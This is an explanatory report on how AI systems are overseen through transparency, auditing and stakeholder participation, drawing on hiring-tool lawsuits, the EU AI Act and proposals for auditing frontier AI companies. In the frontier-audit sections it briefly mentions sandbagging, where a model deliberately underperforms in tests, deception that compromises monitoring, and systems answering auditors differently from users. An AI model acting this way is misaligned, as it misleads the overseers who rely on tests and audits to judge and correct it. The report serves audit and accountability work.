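# Transparency, Auditing and Stakeholder Participation in the Oversight of AI Systems

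## What transparency, auditing and participation mean, and how each could produce control

Oversight of an AI system is the ability of someone other than its builder or operator to learn what the system does, judge it, and have it changed or stopped. Governments, companies and campaigners mostly pursue it by publishing information about the system (transparency), having someone examine it against stated criteria (auditing), or giving the people who build, use or are affected by it a part in decisions (stakeholder participation). Laws and company policies often combine the three, although they serve different purposes.

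### A hiring tool seen from outside

Workday, a Californian company, sells personnel software to employers. In a May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a federal judge described one feature, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and from an applicant's materials, compares the two, and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs in the case, which began in 2023, allege that Workday's software discriminates against applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. Workday calls the claims false and told Reuters that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions (Reuters report, published in Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

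A rejected job applicant learns almost nothing from the rejection, not even whether software graded them. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports one of its arguments, that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. The judge will hear the arguments in March 2027, more than three years after the case began.

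Another suit tests whether job applicants already have a legal right to see and correct the information that AI hiring firms give employers about them. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people this right for reports that outside firms sell to employers. In the complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc.*, two job seekers allege that Eightfold, which scores applicants from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success", produces such reports and gives applicants no chance to see or dispute them. The case had reached federal court by April 2026, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). A win would let applicants correct errors such as a wrong job title or a missing degree, but it would not show how the tool treated other applicants, and discrimination is usually visible only when applicants are compared.

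An outside auditor could make that comparison. The auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or a graduation year, or use real applicants' records to calculate what share of each group the tool graded "strong". The second method requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In *Mobley*, Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence, contained no ages. Workday also says that two different companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer configures the features for itself. If so, a clean result at one employer is weak evidence about the next, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. The vendor and the employer may also be free to ignore the auditor's report.

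Regulators can get further. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited makers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. It found that some tools inferred gender and ethnicity from applicants' names, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, according to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment key takeaways from the ICO report*. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partially accepted all of them (ICO, 2024). That is a good result, but accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee that a company will change its tool, and the companies had consented to the audits. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley, the lead plaintiff, in mostly defeating Workday's motion to dismiss his case. The commission cited its own guidance on AI in hiring,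 as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That guidance has since been deleted, so how much a regulator helps applicants also depends on who runs it.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Three properties of a system determine how much any of these people can find out. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability means that a human can follow how the system reaches its decisions. Auditability means that the system, together with the records and procedures around it, can be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards.

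A system can be transparent, explainable or auditable without being all three. Suppose a vendor publishes the code and all the numerical weights of a neural network that grades job applications. The network is about as transparent as software can be, yet nobody may be able to say why one applicant was graded "fair". A secretive vendor could tell an applicant that the posting asked for Spanish and the CV did not mention it. That explanation may be true, but the applicant has no way of knowing that the tool also marks people down for gaps in employment. A vendor that publishes nothing could still make its tool auditable by logging every grade with the software version and the applicant's age group, then opening the logs to an examiner.

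If Workday describes the data correctly, the missing ages in *Mobley* are a case of disclosure without auditability, because the plaintiffs' lawyers got records they could not use to answer one of their main questions. Someone has to decide which records to keep before anyone knows what an auditor will ask, and there are good reasons for not keeping some of them. The ICO told recruitment firms to hold as little personal information as possible, which is sensible privacy advice but makes it harder to check for bias by age or ethnicity.

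### Who audits, and what they get to see

Auditors classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. Workday, for example, says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer examines the system, as when an employer tests a hiring tool before buying it. The ICO published questions for buyers to ask vendors. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider carries out the examination.

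Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend to distrust first-party audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, arguing that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", a display of safety that replaces actual safety. They prefer external audits, provided credible standards exist for them. Still, internal auditors can work before release and have easy access to the engineers, whereas an outside audit that starts after release may find a harm only once it has spread.

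An auditor's independence also doesn't determine how much access the auditor has. An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the internal workings, including the weights, and grey-box access falls in between, for example by including some internal scores but no weights. An independent auditor with black-box access may therefore know much less than the vendor's own staff. Records can partly make up for this. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, without seeing its internal workings. It compared the scores of people arrested in one Florida county with what they later did, and reported racial bias, an interpretation that the software's maker disputed. Court records are often public in the United States, unlike a private employer's applicant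 files.

### From information to response

For a biased grade to end in a changed tool, four things have to happen:

1. Information about the tool reaches someone.
2. That person can judge it, which takes skill, time and a standard to judge by.
3. The judgment becomes known to others.
4. Someone with power over the tool must respond, because a law, a contract, a court or the loss of customers makes it costly not to.

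Disclosure supplies only the first link, and the other three depend on whoever reads what is disclosed. That can be enough when the readers are experts and have a choice, as when an employer compares two vendors' test results and buys the better tool. A rejected applicant has no such choice. Manheim and colleagues state that transparency alone does not address concerns about risk.

An audit supplies the first two links, given enough access. Whether it supplies the third depends on who controls the report, since a company may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information before publication. The fourth depends on managers, customers, courts or regulators, unless a statute ties it to the audit. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires employers to obtain and publish bias audits. The links also affect one another. A company that expects an audit to harm it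 has a reason to refuse access, so the consensual audits that are easiest to arrange may be those with the weakest consequences.

### Participation and the question of who decides

Participation can enter at any of the four links, so the word covers many different practices. The standard way to distinguish them comes from American urban policy. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, equated participation with citizen power and arranged what she had seen in federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes on eight rungs. The hypothetical examples in the right-hand column below apply her rungs to a hiring tool.

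| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it might look like for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | An applicants' panel that exists for the vendor's publicity |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Classes that teach rejected applicants to please the software |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A notice that software will grade the application |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A survey or focus group of applicants |
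| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Seats on an advisory board that the vendor can overrule |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A union and an employer negotiate which features to switch on |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Workers hold most seats on the body that approves the tool |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A workers' organisation runs the hiring system |

The important boundary is between the fifth rung, placation, and the sixth, partnership. Up to placation, participants may speak and advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. From partnership upward, participants hold part of the fourth link themselves, which neither disclosure nor an audit can give them.

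Arnstein's own cases suggest caution in treating the ladder as a scale of results. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a half-black, half-white neighbourhood discussed six playgrounds, four of which officials had proposed for the white part. When they objected, an official gave a technical account of land costs that most of them could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. In Denver, planners believed that poor residents needed lessons in consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents replied that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, but it changed the programme. The ladder measures participants' power to insist on changes, and willing officials may make changes even when participants lack that power. Arnstein called the ladder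 a simplification, because real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

Providence also shows where participation is weakest, because the residents had a vote but could not judge what they were voting on. In another of Arnstein's examples, members of a neighbourhood council endorsed a new service centre and realised only after it opened that they had lacked technical advisers of their own. With AI the problem can start earlier, because people who do not know that a system has scored them cannot ask for a say. *Power to the People?*, a 2022 paper on participatory AI, holds that people must know they are participating in order to participate.

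Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, gave the field the term "participation-washing" for the misuse of participation. At its simplest, an organisation consults people who cannot change a decision and then presents the decision as partly theirs. This had already happened in city planning, where cities made workshops a condition of building permits and some hosts then held them for show, ignoring what participants said. Sloane and colleagues also look beyond consultation, distinguishing it from participation as work, in which people supply data or labour, often unknowingly or unpaid, and from participation as justice, a long-term partnership on fair terms. Eightfold advertises data on more than a billion people's profiles, according to the complaint against it, so if unpaid work counts as participation, many job seekers have already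 taken part. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) sets a demanding test for participation as justice, that communities help decide whether a model should exist at all, as well as how to build it.

Their main argument against easy remedies is that consultation works when it fits a particular place and group, while software makes money by spreading to places its designers never visited. A vendor might sincerely consult nurses at one hospital, then sell the tool to thousands of employers without consulting their applicants. Timing is another obstacle. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Delgado and co-authors which found that most participation in AI projects comes after the core design decisions. It also cites an analysis by Corbett and co-authors which placed most of the scholarly work on the informing and consulting rungs. Participatory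 design began above those rungs, when Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed it in the 1970s to influence how automation entered the workplace. The workers were backed by strong unions and legal protections. Large American companies took up similar methods in the same period, mainly to make better office products at lower cost, and their users gained little power.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of these mechanisms changes what developers and agencies do, and each needs weighing separately because each can show different things. Theory can show what an auditor with a given level of access could never establish. A controlled test can show whether auditors find a known flaw, and a field experiment can show whether scrutiny causes people to behave differently. Laws, disclosures and case records show what organisations did under real pressures, but usually do not isolate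 the cause. Surveys and interviews show what the people involved believed and wanted, which they may not have acted on.

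## How audits and participation are built into the development and use of AI

Suppose a hiring tool grades an applicant "low" in February, and an auditor investigates a complaint about it in September. By then the vendor may have updated the software several times, and the employer may have changed its settings. Whether the auditor can find out what happened depends largely on what the two companies recorded in February, before the complaint.

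### Records, test access and staff

The most basic record is a log, which software writes automatically as it runs. A useful log entry for a hiring tool would include the time, the job posting, the application, the grade and what the recruiter did next. It would also include the software version and the employer's settings at that moment. With those details and an archived copy of the old version, the auditor can rerun the February application, check that it still gets "low", then change the graduation year and see whether the grade changes. Without them, the auditor can only test the tool as it is in September and guess how it worked in February.

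Documentation helps auditors decide what to test. Data documentation covers where the training data came from, whom it describes and who labelled it. Model documentation covers what the system is for, how its makers tested it and where they know it fails. If the data documentation shows that a vendor trained its tool on ten years of one employer's hiring decisions, an obvious test is whether the tool reproduces that employer's old preferences. An auditor who had only the logs might never think of running it.

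The auditor also needs a test copy that the vendor doesn't alter during testing, and access to the people who built and run the tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how to audit the companies that build the most capable AI models. It argues that auditors should learn how a company works because they can judge how far to trust a document only if they know how it was produced and what incentives its writers faced.

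Companies often fall short on documentation. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see it as time-consuming and optional, partly because many work on several projects at once. Even careful logging can leave gaps. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors but miss breakdowns in how people and AI divide the work. A hiring log might show that the tool graded an application "low" and that the recruiter rejected it a second later, but not whether the recruiter knew they could overrule the tool.

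### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made many of these practices legal duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including hiring. The duties do not yet bind hiring vendors. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities.

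Once the duties apply, a vendor must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including the system's purpose, version, main design choices, training data origin and test results. The vendor must keep the file for ten years. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

The logging duty is looser. Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the vendor's monitoring after sale, and to the user's monitoring of the system in operation. The vendor still has to decide which fields to log. The article names specific items for face recognition at a distance and similar systems,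 such as the start and end of each use and the database searched, but not for hiring tools. Vendors and employers must normally keep logs for at least six months, which is short compared with how long discrimination cases can last. In *Mobley*, which began in 2023, the two sides are still arguing about whose applications the software scored.

The third duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. Article 27 requires some of these organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written account of whom the system could harm and how. According to the text published by the European Commission, the assessment describes the process in which the system will be used, how long and how often it will run, the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks to them. It also covers human oversight and what the organisation will do if a risk materialises. The law firm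 Freshfields says the organisation must finish the assessment before first using the system and update it when relevant factors change.

Most private employers don't have to do an assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. A city council would therefore need an assessment to grade job applicants with a tool that a supermarket chain could use without one.

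Under the Act, a hiring vendor assesses its own work, with no requirement for an outside auditor to check it. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that involves notified bodies, the EU's officially designated outside assessors. Verma and colleagues give a broader account, listing employment among the areas these bodies evaluate. The vendor keeps a file that a regulator may ask for. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also get the file through the regulator if they need it for their work. Rejected applicants have no right to see it, although the Act gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions.

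The duties are weaker than they first appear because a tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is tools intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors change their software often, so the exemption may not last long, but that depends largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

The amended Act's other provision lets vendors process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. That eases the conflict between privacy and bias testing. However, no other party may access the data, and the vendor must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, this means an outside auditor could not receive the data and would have to rely on the vendor's own calculation.

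A hiring vendor may be unable to answer an auditor's questions because it may have built its tool on another company's general-purpose model. The Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the vendor needs, and since the amendment a breach can lead to a fine. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited.

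### A frontier audit from start to finish

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Most outside assessments of such models are still done under confidential contracts negotiated individually, so there is no standard procedure. The procedure Brundage and colleagues recommend borrows heavily from finance and other industries with established auditors.

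An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. The paper lists four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It also recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company that made it. For example, a company's public chatbot might be well controlled while its engineers use an internal version with broader permissions and fewer safeguards, or the company might relax a filter the week after the test.

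The auditor and the company then need criteria to judge by. These can come from laws, industry standards and the company's own published promises, but nobody has yet written detailed criteria for frontier AI that everyone accepts. Early auditors therefore partly set the criteria they apply. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and thresholds for passing before they see any results, as many scientists do, so that neither side can change them later.

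The auditor next needs access to the model, at a minimum through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Access to a version without safeguards is also useful, since it shows the worst that could happen if those safeguards failed. The auditor may also ask for incident reports, meeting notes and records of how the company used its computing power. The computing records can reveal a large undisclosed training run. The company should promise not to view the auditor's test questions or train on them without consent.

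During testing, auditors run their own private tests and attack the system as a malicious user would (red-teaming). They also rerun a sample of the company's tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes what these reruns turn up: coding errors in the original test, scoring methods with unnoticed biases, and models that respond very differently to slightly different wording. Auditors also have to watch for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

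Interviews cover what documents leave out. For instance, a product manager may explain that staff completed a release checklist after executives had set the launch date. The paper recommends interviewing people in safety, security, policy and product teams and comparing actual decision-making with the written policy.

Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. This is fair, since auditors make mistakes, but it also lets the company argue for softer conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would limit that by allowing comments only at set points, recording the company's objections and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. They also expect companies to fix some problems before publication, which is good for safety but may leave readers with a better impression of the company than the auditor's first findings would have given.

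The audit report should give the scope, anything left out and why (including refused access), the level of confidence, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. Executives, the board and sometimes regulators get the full version, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy.

An audit of software that changes every week goes out of date quickly. The paper therefore proposes attaching conditions to each conclusion, such as a model version and a set of safety settings, and downgrading the conclusion automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review them again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. None of these steps obliges a company to follow recommendations, so the paper relies on outside pressure, for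 example from insurers and from governments that could refuse to buy unaudited systems.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary so much in depth that a reader learns little from knowing only that one took place. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

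| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through an API, in several versions; some internal documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the internals; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
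| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; major decisions as they happen; any process the auditor chooses | Highly sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

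The main change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that the auditor goes from relying mostly on the company's own statements to relying mainly on direct evidence. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Longer or more skilled testing might still find such evidence. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. Both levels assume that the company isn't lying.

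AAL-3 drops most of that assumption. An auditor at this level could say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size, because the company's computing records account for all its large runs. Someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. The paper's example is checking an agreement between the United States and China.

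The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When it was published in January 2026, only AAL-1 had been tried, so the confidence it attaches to AAL-3 and AAL-4 was an untested design target. It estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. It describes the costs as very uncertain. It also concedes that AAL-1 would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. If companies start to advertise that they have "passed an audit", the meaning of that claim will depend mainly on the level.

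One weakness of the scheme is that it combines access, time and independence into a single number. An auditor who could read a model's weights but not interview anyone would not fit neatly into any level, and a reader would still need the details.

### Keeping secrets during an audit

Deeper audits give outsiders access to more of a company's secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the risks. The report was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts. An outsider, or a thief who steals an outsider's password, might copy the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Outsiders can also leak information by accident, and their accounts may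 stay open after the work ends.

The table shows part of the report's access–risk matrix, which pairs types of access with types of risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, and a dash means that the report gives no rating.

| Access | Copying the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
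| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing evaluation results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Changing a model's internals ranks as the riskiest form of access overall, because the changes can persist and affect every later user. Even black-box querying carries some risk, because a competitor who collects enough questions and answers can use them to train an imitation of the model, a technique known as distillation. Attackers can also use evaluation results to find where a model's defences are weak.

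The ratings are rough, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They also rate each kind of access separately and don't consider how much an auditor adds to existing risk. Anyone with a subscription can query a public chatbot, for example, so an auditor who does the same adds little risk. Most of the real incidents in the report don't involve auditors. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a reason to handle weights carefully, but it is much weaker evidence that letting an auditor read meeting notes in a company's office is risky.

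Many of the remedies are ordinary security practices, such as hardware keys for logging in, accounts that expire automatically, staff vetting, and systems that let auditors run tests without downloading anything. Brundage and colleagues add company-issued laptops and supervised work on site. A newer option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip that keeps each side's data hidden from the other. This prevents the auditor from taking the model's weights and the developer from seeing the test questions and preparing its model for them. The software group OpenMined has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

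Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer. This is reasonable, since the developer owns the systems, but it also means that the company being audited sets the conditions under which the auditor works.

### How much access is enough?

The Frontier Model Forum's report holds that outside assessments complement a developer's own safety work rather than replace it. It argues that internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do, and that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure work. Their results are hard to compare because no technical standards exist, and fully rerunning a developer's tests takes time and may expose trade secrets. The report considers outsiders most useful when they offer something the developer lacks, such as expertise in biological weapons or a new method of attack. Developers therefore choose when and how closely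 to involve them, and should provide "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and weights.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models, agree that audits don't replace internal work, but they object to letting the company decide so much about the audit. Although internal safety teams may know the system best, they work under pressure to approve a launch on time. If the same company picks the assessor, the timing and the scope, some of that pressure carries over to the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the scope when something looks wrong, and draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

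The disagreement is mostly about who decides what an auditor needs to see. The Forum's rule of minimum access can work well for checking a single claim. If a developer says its model scored just below a danger threshold on a test, an outsider needs a near-identical model, the test and the scoring rules, but not the meeting notes. The rule fails for claims that something does not exist. An auditor cannot know in advance which document would disprove "we have no riskier model in internal use", so any narrow selection of records will tend to confirm it.

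Security concerns explain only part of the gap between the two sides, because on-site work and secure enclaves would let auditors see many secrets while keeping them protected. Expertise also explains some of it, and companies' dislike of bad publicity may too. European rules haven't settled the matter. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that what counts as sufficient remains unclear. Controlled tests can measure how much more auditors find with deeper access, but they can't determine who should have the power to grant it.

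The Forum's report also counts some work as "third-party" that is closer to contracting. In what it calls supplementation, outside experts design tests for the developer's internal use. A biologist who designs such tests may make a model much safer, but nobody outside the company learns anything from them.

### Who takes part, when and how

People affected by a hiring tool rarely get an auditor's access, but they can contribute a lot without it. Someone who left work for two years to care for a parent may suspect that the software penalises employment gaps long before an auditor thinks to test for it. Whether anyone hears this concern and takes it into account depends on how the organiser designs the participation process.

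The first decision is whom to involve. Volunteers are easy to find, but they tend to be people with spare time or strong opinions. Drawing names at random gives a better cross-section of the public, but a random group of 30 may include nobody whom a hiring tool has harmed. Unions and disability organisations bring experience and answer to their members. But unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, and the people with most at stake here are rejected applicants, who have no organisation. The employer has their addresses, so it could invite a random sample of them. This would cost little, and the employer would probably learn more than it would from a survey of new hires.

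The method affects what participants can contribute:

- A standing panel meets repeatedly, so its members have time to learn how the system works. They may also grow close to the organisation they advise.
- A workshop takes a day or two and suits a concrete question, such as what a rejection letter should explain. The organiser usually sets the question.
- Public comment lets anyone respond in writing to a draft rule or plan. It reaches many people at low cost but favours those who can write a technical submission, often companies and their lawyers.
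- In an audit led by users, the people affected decide what to test and do the testing.

User-led audits are the most independent of these because users don't need the company's invitation. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and posted pairs of photos to test it. Twitter's researchers later measured a difference in favour of white faces, and in 2021 the company largely stopped cropping photos automatically. Anyone could see the crops, but applicants to a private employer usually can't see their grades, so they would have to send in paired applications and compare the replies. That takes coordination and may break the vendor's terms of use. User-led audits are good at revealing possible problems, but an auditor with access to the logs can more easily find the cause.

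The organiser must also decide how binding the participants' conclusions will be. They might be advice that the employer can ignore. The employer might promise a written answer to each recommendation, which would make ignoring one more embarrassing. Or the participants might hold a veto or a share of the decision. Only this last arrangement counts as power rather than tokenism on Arnstein's ladder.

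The AI Act stays on the lower rungs of the ladder of participation. From December 2027, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, which corresponds to the "informing" rung. For fundamental rights impact assessments, recital 96 suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Recitals explain a law but create no duties, so a city council could complete its assessment without speaking to any applicants.

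German labour law goes further in the Works Constitution Act, which requires an employer to get the consent of the works council, which employees elect, for any guidelines on selecting people to hire. Since 2021 this explicitly includes guidelines that AI helped to draw up. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. When a council has to assess an AI system, the law also treats outside expert advice as necessary, and the employer pays for it. Arnstein's Providence residents lacked such help in judging plans. But the council represents employees and has only indirect reasons to look after applicants.

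### Early and binding, or late and advisory

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group signs a three-year contract for a hiring tool and starts using it in March. In June it surveys applicants, and many say they suspect the tool marks people down for career gaps. The group passes this on to the vendor, which replies that it trained one model for all its customers and won't retrain it for one of them. The contract gives the group no right to test the tool and no way out before the third year, so the group adds a notice to its website that software helps to grade applications. The group may have sincerely wanted applicants' views, but by June it could not easily change much besides the notice.

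Now suppose the hospital starts a year earlier, before it has chosen a vendor. It forms a panel of recent applicants, recruiters, nurses and a disability organisation, and pays for a technical adviser the panel chooses. The panel writes some of the conditions a vendor must meet to win the contract: career gaps must not lower a grade, the log must record the software version and settings behind every grade, and an auditor may test the tool each year. The hospital may end the contract if older applicants get "low" much more often than equally qualified younger ones. It also agrees in writing not to switch the tool on without the panel's approval.

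The second process costs more and takes longer, and fewer vendors will bid. The panel may also make mistakes, such as rejecting a tool that would have treated applicants more fairly than the hospital's tired recruiters do. In return, applicants' complaints shape the purchase while the hospital can still choose another vendor. The auditor also gains a standard for judging the tool and records that the vendor might not have volunteered.

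When stakeholders take part and how much power they have are separate choices, and getting only one of them right may not be enough. If a hospital holds an early workshop with no binding role, it can ignore the results and buy the cheapest tool. If a panel can veto the tool only after the contract is signed, a veto would mean paying for three years of software that nobody uses, so the panel would face heavy pressure to approve.

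Software is also harder to oversee than a building because an update can change how a hiring tool works after the panel has approved it. If the panel disbands once the tool is running, its approval covers only the version it saw. To keep its influence, the panel would need notice of major updates and the right to withdraw approval. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the audited system changes.

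## What theory says an outside auditor can establish

Suppose a hospital may end its contract for a hiring tool if the tool treats older applicants unfairly. The hospital needs an auditor to measure how differently the tool treats older and younger applicants. Even if no records are falsified, chance limits how precisely the auditor can measure this. If the company supplying the tool also controls what the auditor sees, the auditor may be able to establish very little.

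### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the auditor compares selection rates, meaning the share of each age group that the tool grades "good" or "strong". Two samples will differ a little by luck alone. The usual 95% margin of error for the gap between two rates is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two samples. With rates near 50% and 100 applicants per group, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 14 percentage points. An auditor who found a 10-point gap could not rule out that the true gap was zero, or that it was 24 points. With 2,500 applicants per group, the margin falls to about 3 points. Because of the square root, 25 times as much data makes the estimate only five times as precise. The formula also assumes random samples. If the vendor picks the files, a bigger sample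 may only give a more precise wrong answer.

Discrimination is harder to detect in small groups, especially in hiring, where most applicants are rejected. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for a standard statistical test to show discrimination. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, the test can show discrimination against a group of ten only if at least nine of them are rejected. If the tool rejects 90% of applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected. In a group of ten, all ten would be rejected by chance about a third of the time.

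A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the auditor had too few cases. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted a 15-point gap in their data. A test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and turning to other evidence, such as which features the tool uses. If only eight disabled people applied for a job, an auditor will probably learn more from the tool's documentation than from the applicants' grades.

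An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If a rule allows a tool to misgrade at most 5% of applicants, a tool that misgrades 20% of one group and 3% of everyone else complies as long as that group makes up less than about 12% of applicants. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates how much sampling it takes to check such a group separately. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, an auditor who draws applications at random needs about 10,000 of them to get 100 from the group. An auditor who knows who belongs to the group can sample its members directly, which is another reason the missing ages in *Mobley* matter.

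Borderline results can depend on how a computer does its arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares runs of the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower precision. Of the 17 pass–fail verdicts that sampling error had already left uncertain, 6 changed, while none of the 43 clearer ones did. The result of a different test, of whether two groups were close enough to count as equal, changed in one case that had looked settled. Auditors should therefore record these settings, but rounding is unlikely to explain a wide gap in a large sample.

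### When the auditor gets different answers

An auditor often gives the company notice and then sends test cases through an interface that the company runs. The answers may differ from those that ordinary users get. The difference is sometimes innocent, for instance when the test copy lacks an employer's settings, but a company facing a fine also has a reason to give the auditor better answers than it gives users.

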